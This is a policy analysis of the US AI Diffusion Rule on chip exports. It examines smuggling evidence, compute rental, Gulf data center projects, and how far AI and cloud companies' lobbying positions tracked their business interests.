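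Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $17,700 each, the price implied by the Supermicro case. Some of the gap could be ordinary servers or bookkeeping differences, but Malaysia is only one smuggling route, so the gap still makes Epoch AI's lower figures look reasonable.

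### The main cases

| Case | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | US indictment, 2026 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | News investigation |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | Fraud case in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | US plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | US charges |

The first two cases in the table, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in public allegations, and neither is proven. The Supermicro indictment concerns $2.5 billion of servers, but prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents, reached China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look. Hao Global's 1,776 is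 the only figure in the table that rests on a plea deal.

Anthropic was therefore right to say in 2025 that smuggling was a large business, but it is still unclear whether China obtained a few hundred thousand chips this way or more than a million.

### Which provisions would have applied?

The license requirement would have mattered most. The company that bought Supermicro's servers ordered many times the yearly limit for the small-order exception, so it could not have used it. For each larger order, the exporter would have had to send BIS an application with the purchase order attached. According to the indictment, the buyer did not have enough space to store the servers or any way to use them all. An official reviewing the application might have discovered this by asking where the 80,000 chips would be installed.

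Megaspeed would have needed a license or approved status too. If it had applied for national status in Malaysia, BIS would have checked its owners for Chinese influence and required an inventory of its chips twice a year. C4ADS found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. An accurate inventory should have shown that 50,000 chips were missing, and BIS could have inspected the sites if it suspected the inventory was false.

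The country cap would have limited smuggling even if BIS had approved every smuggler's application. Malaysia as a whole could have received only about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, about a third of the Supermicro total. But the cap would have applied to smugglers and honest buyers alike, so a smuggler that applied first could have used up the allocation and left none for a Malaysian bank that applied later.

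In the smuggling section of its comment, Anthropic called a "global licensing requirement" crucial and credited the rule with closing gaps that shell companies used, but it justified the caps mostly as a way to keep data centers in America. Microsoft's plan to drop the caps but keep the security conditions could therefore have preserved most of the protection against smuggling, provided BIS still had to approve large orders.

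Some smuggling would have continued even with the caps. About 160,000 of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate date from 2024, before the rule existed, and the $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China in April and May 2025, around the date when companies had to start complying. Buyers may also have hurried to get chips before that date. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. That is almost twice what a full country cap of chips would have cost. But the export figure also includes ordinary computers, and BIS planned to count only licensed chips toward the cap, so early purchases that needed no license would not have counted.

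Smugglers might also have moved to Tier 1. A buyer there could get chips by signing a certificate, and according to AGORA's copy of the rule, the exporter had to send BIS that certificate only once the buyer's chips reached 253 million TPP. That is about 16,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine times the yearly limit on small orders from Tier 2. A front company in Japan with a Japanese owner on paper could therefore have bought 15,000 H100s without BIS receiving its certificate. Anthropic did not mention this gap, though it wanted a lower limit for small orders from Tier 2. IAPS's more general remedy was to verify where the chips were and limit imports by any country, including an ally, that failed to uphold the controls.

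### Was Oracle right about cloud companies?

Ken Glueck of Oracle argued that a cloud company's chips are hard to divert because the company owns and watches them. No large American cloud company is among the alleged smugglers in Epoch AI's list. The Supermicro case involved staff at the server maker and a company that resold its servers.

Megaspeed does not fit Glueck's argument, because it is a cloud company. If the allegations are true, it used its status as a data center operator to buy chips and then sent them to China. A company that owns its chips can protect them from theft by outsiders, but ownership does not stop the company from smuggling them itself. Glueck's argument therefore depends on the company's reputation and on what it would lose if caught. Oracle and Microsoft would risk far more than Megaspeed, which was founded in 2023.

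That is a good reason to treat established cloud companies differently from unknown ones, as the rule did with universal status, but not to exempt every data center that calls itself a cloud provider. The small firms that would have gained most from such an exemption are the hardest to check.

### Renting computing power

A Chinese developer can also rent chips that stay abroad. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company had earlier signed the rental agreement through a Singapore-registered subsidiary, and that the Malaysian data center company asked it to register locally instead to avoid scrutiny.

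Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies legally rent through the cloud, which may provide as much computing power as smuggling does. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent. If Chinese companies rented 7% of those, they would have had about 630,000, nearly as many as in Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share they actually rented.

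The AI Diffusion Rule would have directly stopped little of this renting. Its restrictions on renting applied to training closed models with more than 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them for 90 days to reach the threshold. A Chinese company that rented 2,000 for the same period would have reached about 6% of it. The rule also let approved operators rent out chips for running finished models.

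The caps could have indirectly limited Chinese companies' use of chips abroad by leaving fewer to rent. ByteDance's expected lease of 628 megawatts in Malaysia could power about 450,000 H100s, nine times the country cap. But several companies with national approval could together have supplied that many without counting against the cap. The remote access rule of November 2026 addresses these rentals more directly because it applies regardless of the size of the Chinese customer's model.

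By then, legal sales might also have supplied China with about as many chips as smuggling had. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report cited in Crawford (2026), *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*. If Beijing admits them, Chinese companies will receive almost as many chips at once as Epoch AI thinks smugglers supplied in two years.

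### Why Anthropic expected data centers to move abroad

Anthropic also wrote that foreign governments could offer hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to American companies that built on their territory. It said the United States could become a "net consumer of compute" within three to five years, relying on foreign data centers to run its models and perhaps to train them. It compared this to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which American companies developed first and Chinese companies now dominate.

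Anthropic also argued that there were not enough chips or electrical components to build at full speed both in the United States and abroad. If so, chips installed in Abu Dhabi would otherwise have gone to places like Virginia, and a cap on foreign sites would increase the number in the United States. But Google and Microsoft had described shortages of American power and electricians. If those are the real limits, foreign sites can use chips that would otherwise sit idle until an American data center was ready, and a cap would reduce the world's computing power without adding much to America's.

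### What the Gulf states announced and built

On 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the rule, Trump and the president of the UAE attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus was to be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 would lead a group that included American partners, under a new technology agreement between the two governments.

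The first gigawatt includes Stargate UAE, the data center project that OpenAI had announced that month. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that by December 2026, G42 had finished two buildings with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts. That is 4% of the five gigawatts, and the finished buildings may not have all their chips.

Companies also needed licenses, because earlier controls still covered the UAE. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there, in addition to the equivalent of 21,500 it had accumulated under Biden. The total is about 26,000 H100-equivalents, since an A100 has a little under a third of an H100's computing power. The same month, the department said it had authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents.

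The table compares Microsoft's licenses and the Abu Dhabi campus with the rule's limits. For the campus, it assumes that H100s use all the power, at 1.4 kilowatts each.

| Project | Stage | H100-equivalents | Compared with the country cap | Worldwide total one American owner would need under the 7% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's UAE licenses | Licensed | 26,000 | About half | 370,000 |
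| First 200 megawatts | Buildings complete | 140,000 | About 3 times | 2 million |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | Partly built | 710,000 | 14 times | 10 million |
| Whole campus, 5 gigawatts | Announced | 3.6 million | 71 times | 51 million |

Microsoft's chips would have fit within either limit. The first 200 megawatts would have far exceeded the country cap but could have fit within the 7% limit of a very large American company. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the five owned an average of about 2.4 million each, 7% of which is about 170,000. If each had used its full 7%, the five could have placed about 850,000 in the UAE, enough for Stargate UAE but not for the whole campus.

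G42 could not have used universal status, because the UAE was not in Tier 1. With national status, it could have had about 270,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Its 133,000 licensed chips would have fit within the 2026 limit, and so would the first two buildings if they held H100s. But if newer, more efficient chips provided twice as much computing power from the same electricity, the buildings would hold 280,000 H100-equivalents, slightly above the 2026 limit.

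If BIS had given G42 national status, the caps would probably have had little effect on what G42 and Microsoft had built or licensed by December 2026. But they would have restricted the planned projects. G42 could not have owned all of Stargate UAE before 2028, and no company was large enough to own the whole campus under the 7% limit.

### Where the computing power is

| Measure | United States | China |
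|---|---|---|
| Share of known GPU clusters' performance, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Share of AI computing power that arrived since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |

The table shows that the United States still had most of the world's AI computing power almost 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce the rule. The first row is from Epoch AI's list of large clusters and the second is from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which describes estimates based on customs records and Chinese production. Because the methods differ, the three-percentage-point drop between the rows may not reflect a real decline in the American share.

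American companies are also planning large sites at home. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one site in New Mexico will host 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, almost a third of the world total that Stanford HAI reported. Developers evidently did not need a legal limit to keep building in the United States.

This is evidence against the urgency of Anthropic's warning, but the warning covered three to five years, a period that ends between 2028 and 2030. A national share also may not reveal whether frontier training has moved. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, so one of them could move its largest training cluster to the Gulf and the American share would barely change.

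The Gulf's advantages have been less reliable than Anthropic expected. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi campus, at full capacity, could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The UAE would therefore have to build a lot of new generating capacity, as an American state would. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the UAE decided to replace the single site with smaller, hardened ones in different places after Iran named the campus as a target.

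AI developers can still raise money from foreign governments. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) says that Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. But foreign investment does not by itself move data centers abroad, because OpenAI can spend the money in New Mexico as easily as in Abu Dhabi.

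### Should a majority have to stay?

On 31 July 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to keep part of the rule in its replacement. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they conceded that critics had "rightfully" called the rule complicated and burdensome. But they wanted to keep incentives for companies to place most of the computing infrastructure used to train frontier models in the United States, and strong security requirements for sites abroad. Like Anthropic, they cited chips, solar panels and batteries as warnings.

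Their request was narrower than the rule's 50% limit, which covered all of a company's advanced chips, including those that only ran finished models. Microsoft's point that foreign customers need data centers nearby is a good argument for running models in India or Poland, but it doesn't apply to training, because no customer is waiting for an answer while a model trains. A company could keep its training clusters in the United States and still serve Indian customers from India.

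The argument about local users is also weak for a campus as large as Abu Dhabi's. The UAE has about 11 million people, and 3.6 million H100-equivalents would be about one for every three residents. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Many of the customers for those exports could be in nearby countries and would still benefit from shorter distances. But if American companies also began to rely on the campus, they would have the dependence Anthropic had warned about.

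The administration never issued a replacement rule that included the senators' provision. The provision would have been harder for BIS to enforce than the 50% limit on all chips, because BIS would have needed to know which clusters each company used for training.

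## How far each company's position followed its business

In early 2025 Oracle, Google, Amazon and Microsoft rented out computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the customers. All four sellers objected to the rule or its limits. OpenAI wanted to loosen the rule for more countries, while Anthropic wanted to tighten it. Nearly all the companies said their proposals would help the United States compete with China, so readers can't tell from the arguments alone how far each company was protecting its own business.

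### What each company sold, rented and owned

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. At the time, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. These cloud providers needed chips for their own use too. Google trained its own models, and Epoch AI says Microsoft rented some of its computing power from Oracle and smaller cloud companies. Because the rule counted chips by owner, its percentage limits would have applied directly to the cloud providers and affected OpenAI and Anthropic only through them.

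All four sellers had built or planned data centers in Malaysia, a Tier 2 country. Oracle (2024) announced it would invest more than $6.5 billion there. Microsoft planned to invest $2.2 billion, according to *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*. Baseline's *Oracle investing $6.5 billion in Malaysia* mentions Amazon's plans, and Fortune (2025) names Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the investors in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

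Several of the companies also had financial ties to one another or to the Gulf. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Google had invested about $3 billion in it. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, had backed OpenAI and its Stargate data center project.

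| Company | Computing power | Business in Tier 2 countries | Important ties | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Sold it | Malaysia | ByteDance and OpenAI were customers | Withdraw the rule |
| Google | Sold it and used it | Malaysia | Part-owner and supplier of Anthropic | Reduce the burden on cloud providers |
| Amazon | Sold it and used it | Malaysia | Part-owner and supplier of Anthropic | Stop limiting friendly countries |
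| Microsoft | Sold it, used it and rented some | Malaysia, Poland, UAE | Investor in OpenAI and G42 | Remove the caps, keep the security conditions |
| OpenAI | Rented it | No sites announced before May 2025 | Microsoft and MGX were investors | Move more countries into Tier 1 |
| Anthropic | Rented it | No known sites | Amazon and Google were investors | Enforce the rule and tighten it |

### Why the percentage limits hurt smaller companies more

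Suppose two American companies with universal status each want a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, where the 7% limit applies. One has a million worldwide, including the planned site, and the other has 100,000.

| | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| Total worldwide (H100-equivalents) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| The site's share of the total | 2% | 20% |
| Most it could place in Malaysia | 70,000 | 7,000 |
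| Chips it would have to add elsewhere first | None | About 186,000 |

The larger company could build the site and two more like it. The smaller one would first have to nearly triple in size, with all of that growth outside Malaysia. At the smaller company's current size, the site would also use most of the 25% of computing power that the company could place across all Tier 2 countries.

A percentage limit favors large companies, because small ones cannot do the same business with proportionally smaller sites. A customer that needs 20,000 chips for one large job needs them close together, whichever company supplies them, so a small provider that wins one such customer abroad can exceed the limit immediately.

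### Oracle had more to lose than Microsoft

The calculation fits what Patel and colleagues found when they compared the rule with planned data centers. Microsoft would be at the limit in Malaysia, while Oracle was "way over the limitations" and stood to lose the most. Oracle's cloud business was much smaller than Microsoft's, but its announced investment in Malaysia was about three times as large. In 2022 Oracle's cloud business was about a tenth the size of Microsoft's or Amazon's, according to *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), though it had grown quickly since then.

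Much of that bet depended on ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips and used most of Oracle's AI capacity in Southeast Asia. They expected the two companies' largest shared cluster there to reach 600 to 700 megawatts by mid-2026, and perhaps 2 gigawatts by 2028. These are an outside firm's estimates, but Oracle itself told investors in 2024 that losing TikTok as a customer in the United States could reduce its revenue and profit (Fortune, 2024).

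By a rough calculation, Oracle might have been well over the 7% limit. It committed to more than 2 gigawatts of data center capacity from November 2023 to January 2025. If 2 gigawatts were running outside Malaysia, the shared cluster was in Malaysia and used 650 megawatts, and every megawatt supported the same amount of computing power, the cluster would make up about 25% of Oracle's total. If Oracle owned only a third of the cluster's chips, the share would still be about 10%. The estimate leaves out Oracle's older data centers, but Oracle would have needed more than 9 gigawatts worldwide to bring a 650-megawatt cluster down to 7%.

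Growth in the United States would have raised Oracle's allowance in Malaysia only slowly. Oracle was supplying OpenAI from a planned site of about 880 megawatts in Abilene, Texas. Under the 7% limit, adding that site would have allowed only about 66 more megawatts in Malaysia, a tenth of the shared cluster.

Oracle's acceptance of controls on China also suited this business. ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries needed a US license to buy advanced AI chips but not to rent them, so those controls gave ByteDance a reason to rent from Oracle. The percentage limits, by contrast, would have restricted how much Oracle could supply. Oracle's largest AI customer was a Chinese company of the kind that worried BIS, though the argument Oracle's Ken Glueck made about banks and manufacturers may be correct.

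Oracle kept expanding in the region after BIS stopped enforcing the rule. In July 2025 it was planning to lease sites on the Indonesian island of Batam that could support at least 120 megawatts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan (Correct)* (2025). The sites belonged to DayOne, whose largest customer was ByteDance. To stay within the 7% limit with 120 megawatts in Indonesia, Oracle would have needed about 1.7 gigawatts worldwide.

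The four sellers' requests roughly matched their exposure. Oracle, far over the limit, wanted the whole rule gone. Microsoft, close to the limit, wanted the caps removed. Google and Amazon made milder complaints, and Patel and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the rule would constrain the large American cloud companies as a group in the next few years. But individual estimates of exposure exist only for Oracle and Microsoft, so the match could partly be coincidence.

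### Where self-interest explains less

Self-interest can also explain why Microsoft wanted to keep the security conditions. It could afford them more easily than competitors with small sites, and it had already accepted similar conditions for its work with G42. Without the caps, Microsoft would have escaped a limit it was about to reach, while the conditions would still have kept less secure rivals out of the market.

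Patel and colleagues called the rule "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google", meaning that it served those companies at their competitors' expense. They make a good case that the rule favored large American cloud companies over local ones in Tier 2 countries. But none of the three defended the rule in public. A company that had obtained an advantage through regulation would normally try to keep it, but Microsoft asked the government to remove limits that restricted its smaller rivals even more. Microsoft evidently valued the freedom to expand more than an advantage over Oracle.

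Anthropic could have gained from the caps as a cloud customer if chips were as scarce as it told BIS they were. Patel and colleagues expected the rule to move chips from local firms in Tier 2 countries to the large American cloud companies, or back to the United States. Amazon and Google might then have had more computing power to rent to Anthropic.

The benefit would probably have been modest. Anthropic would have competed for those chips with OpenAI, Meta and every other large developer. Some of the chips it rented were designed by Amazon and Google, and a local company in Malaysia could not have bought those anyway. And if the United States was short of electricity rather than chips, limits on foreign sites could have left Anthropic with less computing power.

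OpenAI's position is harder to explain this way. OpenAI also rented nearly all its chips and needed more of them, so by the same reasoning it should have supported the caps. Instead, it wanted to let far more countries buy chips without limits.

Loyalty to suppliers may explain why OpenAI's request moved in the same direction as those of its suppliers, Microsoft and Oracle, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's position. Anthropic's suppliers, Amazon and Google, were also its largest corporate investors. Both disliked the rule, and Anthropic opposed them. A shortage of chips explains Anthropic's position but not OpenAI's.

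Business interests could still explain OpenAI's position. The company had an investor in Abu Dhabi and was about to offer foreign governments help with building data centers, so it had more to gain from open markets than an ordinary customer did. This is plausible, but an explanation that needs a new fact for each company could have fitted almost any set of requests. If Anthropic had asked for looser limits, a critic could have said that it wanted Amazon and Google to build wherever power was cheap.

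Opposing its investors may also have been less risky for Anthropic than it seems. Amazon and Google held minority stakes, and both wanted Anthropic to keep growing and renting computing capacity from them. Neither had made opposition to the rule a major public cause, so they had little reason to punish Anthropic for supporting it. Anthropic's position is evidence that its investors did not control its policy, but only weak evidence that it was sacrificing its own interests.

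### Beliefs about how soon AI would matter

Anthropic may also have differed from Oracle and Microsoft because they had different beliefs about when powerful AI would arrive. If powerful AI was as close as Anthropic thought, an advantage in chips during 2026 could matter more than a share of the Malaysian market in 2035. Oracle's Glueck and Microsoft's Smith worried more about the longer-term market.

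In his Senate testimony, Smith compared AI to electricity, arguing that countries gain most from such a technology by adopting it quickly and broadly, whether or not they invented it. He noted that more than 700 million people still had no electricity at home nearly 150 years after Thomas Edison's light bulb. On this view, AI will take a long time to spread, and the United States should help other countries adopt American systems. Smith also acknowledged the short term, calling the contest "both a sprint and a marathon".

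OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. OpenAI, like Anthropic, therefore expected very capable systems soon, and timing does not explain why their positions differed. They disagreed more over what could go wrong if American AI spread to friendly countries. Anthropic was more worried about stolen model weights, and OpenAI about those countries adopting Chinese systems.

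Anthropic held its general view before the rule existed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an October 2024 essay that democracies should block or delay their adversaries' access to chips. This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the argument for this dispute, but the company already depended on scarce chips when he wrote the essay, so its view could still have reflected its business interest.

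Timing alone does not easily explain Anthropic's later change of emphasis. By May 2026, fewer months than ever remained before Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive, yet its policy paper did not ask for caps on friendly countries. Anthropic may have changed its mind about the caps, or it may have seen no chance that the Trump administration would bring them back.

Belief and commercial interest are hardest to tell apart in Microsoft's case. Microsoft sells cloud services around the world, so it has good commercial reasons to promote the idea that whoever spreads their technology most widely will win, though Smith may also believe this and it may be true.

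### Appeals to a new administration

The companies were addressing a president who had just taken office and disliked much of his predecessor's AI policy. This helps explain their language, such as Oracle's title *America Last?*, and may also help explain why Microsoft became more critical after January.

Each company's business explains much less about what it asked for. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares the positions of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and finds that all four wanted Trump to revise the rule but disagreed about how. In February, a company could reasonably have thought that the administration would welcome either looser or stricter limits. *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf* (Halligan, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials were considering ways to strengthen the restrictions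 while simplifying them.

Anthropic became less accommodating to officials as the deadline approached. It added a request not to delay the rule when they were known to be considering changes. If it had mainly wanted to please them, it would have done better to stay quiet.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, a bill in Congress later in 2025, tested the companies' positions on another company's exports. It would have given American customers a right of first refusal over certain AI chips, requiring Nvidia to offer them the chips before it could get permission to export them. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill on 9 October, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*.

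Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and officials at Amazon's cloud division privately told Senate staff that they did too, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*. Anthropic also supported it. Google and Meta took no position, and Nvidia objected that the bill would restrict competition and leave other countries with less computing power. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report, so the evidence for Amazon's support is weaker than for Microsoft's.

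Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill after warning in February against limiting chips for friendly countries. Whether this was a reversal depends on which foreign customers' orders would have had to wait, and accounts of the bill differ. BusinessWorld refers to foreign customers in general, while Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) describes a measure aimed at sales to China and other embargoed countries. If Bloomberg's narrower description is right, Microsoft could support the bill and still want Poland and India to have reliable supplies.

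The bill would also have helped American cloud companies by moving them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for Nvidia's chips. investingLive (2025) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic favored a clause letting "trusted entities" export without licenses, which would have made it easier for an approved cloud company to build abroad.

If self-interest explains their positions, cloud companies should resist limits on their own data centers but support limits on sales to buyers they compete with for chips. Microsoft did this, and Amazon reportedly did too. This is better evidence for self-interest than the dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule because it tests a clear prediction on a new case. Their position also fits a sincere view that American companies can be trusted with chips abroad and Chinese companies can't, although that view also serves their business interests.

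Google is a partial exception, because it did not back the bill even though it also sold cloud services and could have benefited from the same clause. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so getting Nvidia's chips sooner may have mattered less to it. But Amazon also designs chips, so this can't be the whole explanation.

By 20 November, White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject the bill, Bloomberg Government reported. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were therefore supporting a measure the administration opposed, which is further reason to doubt that they simply asked for whatever Trump wanted.

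### Anthropic's break with its trade association

In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members included Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company left because ITI had asked Congress to remove three export-control measures from the defense bill. The measures would let Congress review licenses for sensitive chips going to adversaries, push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and require companies to track their AI chips.

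Leaving a trade association is a small sacrifice compared with losing a supplier, but Anthropic gave up its voice in an organization that lobbied for it on other subjects. It had also held the same position on China for 18 months under an administration that was often hostile to it, which is some evidence of conviction. But the measures would also have served Anthropic's commercial interests by handicapping its Chinese competitors.

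The episode is also awkward for OpenAI, which in March 2025 had asked for tighter controls on China and for security features built into chips. It now belonged to ITI, an association that opposed a bill on tracking chips. Curi quotes an ITI spokesperson who called opposition to the three measures the "broad consensus position" of its members. Membership does not prove that OpenAI agreed, and it may have objected to the bill's details.

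### Anthropic's money from the Gulf

In April 2025, Anthropic warned BIS that foreign state money could draw data centers abroad. In July, Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that Anthropic would find it much harder to remain among the leading developers without Gulf capital.

Anthropic raised money from Gulf investors. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, joined another of $65 billion, and bought more shares when Anthropic went public that November. An MGX spokesperson put the unrealized gain on its stake at about $20 billion. MGX's founding partners included G42, which was leading the Abu Dhabi campus. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that the Qatar Investment Authority,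 which had invested before, also took part in the $65 billion round.

Amodei's defense was that taking a purely financial investment is different from building large AI clusters in the Gulf. The distinction is reasonable, because a government that owns shares in Anthropic does not control its chips or model weights, and the company can spend the money on data centers in the United States. MGX said the $65 billion round would pay for more computing capacity for Claude, but did not say the capacity had to be in the UAE.

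But a large investor can influence a company without controlling any chips, especially if the company expects to ask it for more money. Anthropic no longer asked for caps in its May 2026 policy paper, published three months after MGX co-led the $30 billion round. The timing is consistent with Anthropic softening its position for its investors, but also with it giving up on a rule the government had stopped enforcing a year earlier.

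The measures Anthropic supported in September 2026 are not a good test of MGX's influence either. They concerned China and other adversaries, chipmaking equipment, and chip tracking, so Anthropic could back them without asking for a limit on data centers in Abu Dhabi.

MGX also invested repeatedly in OpenAI and co-led its $122 billion round, yet OpenAI belonged to the association that Anthropic left over export controls. Any influence MGX had did not bring the two companies to the same position on China.
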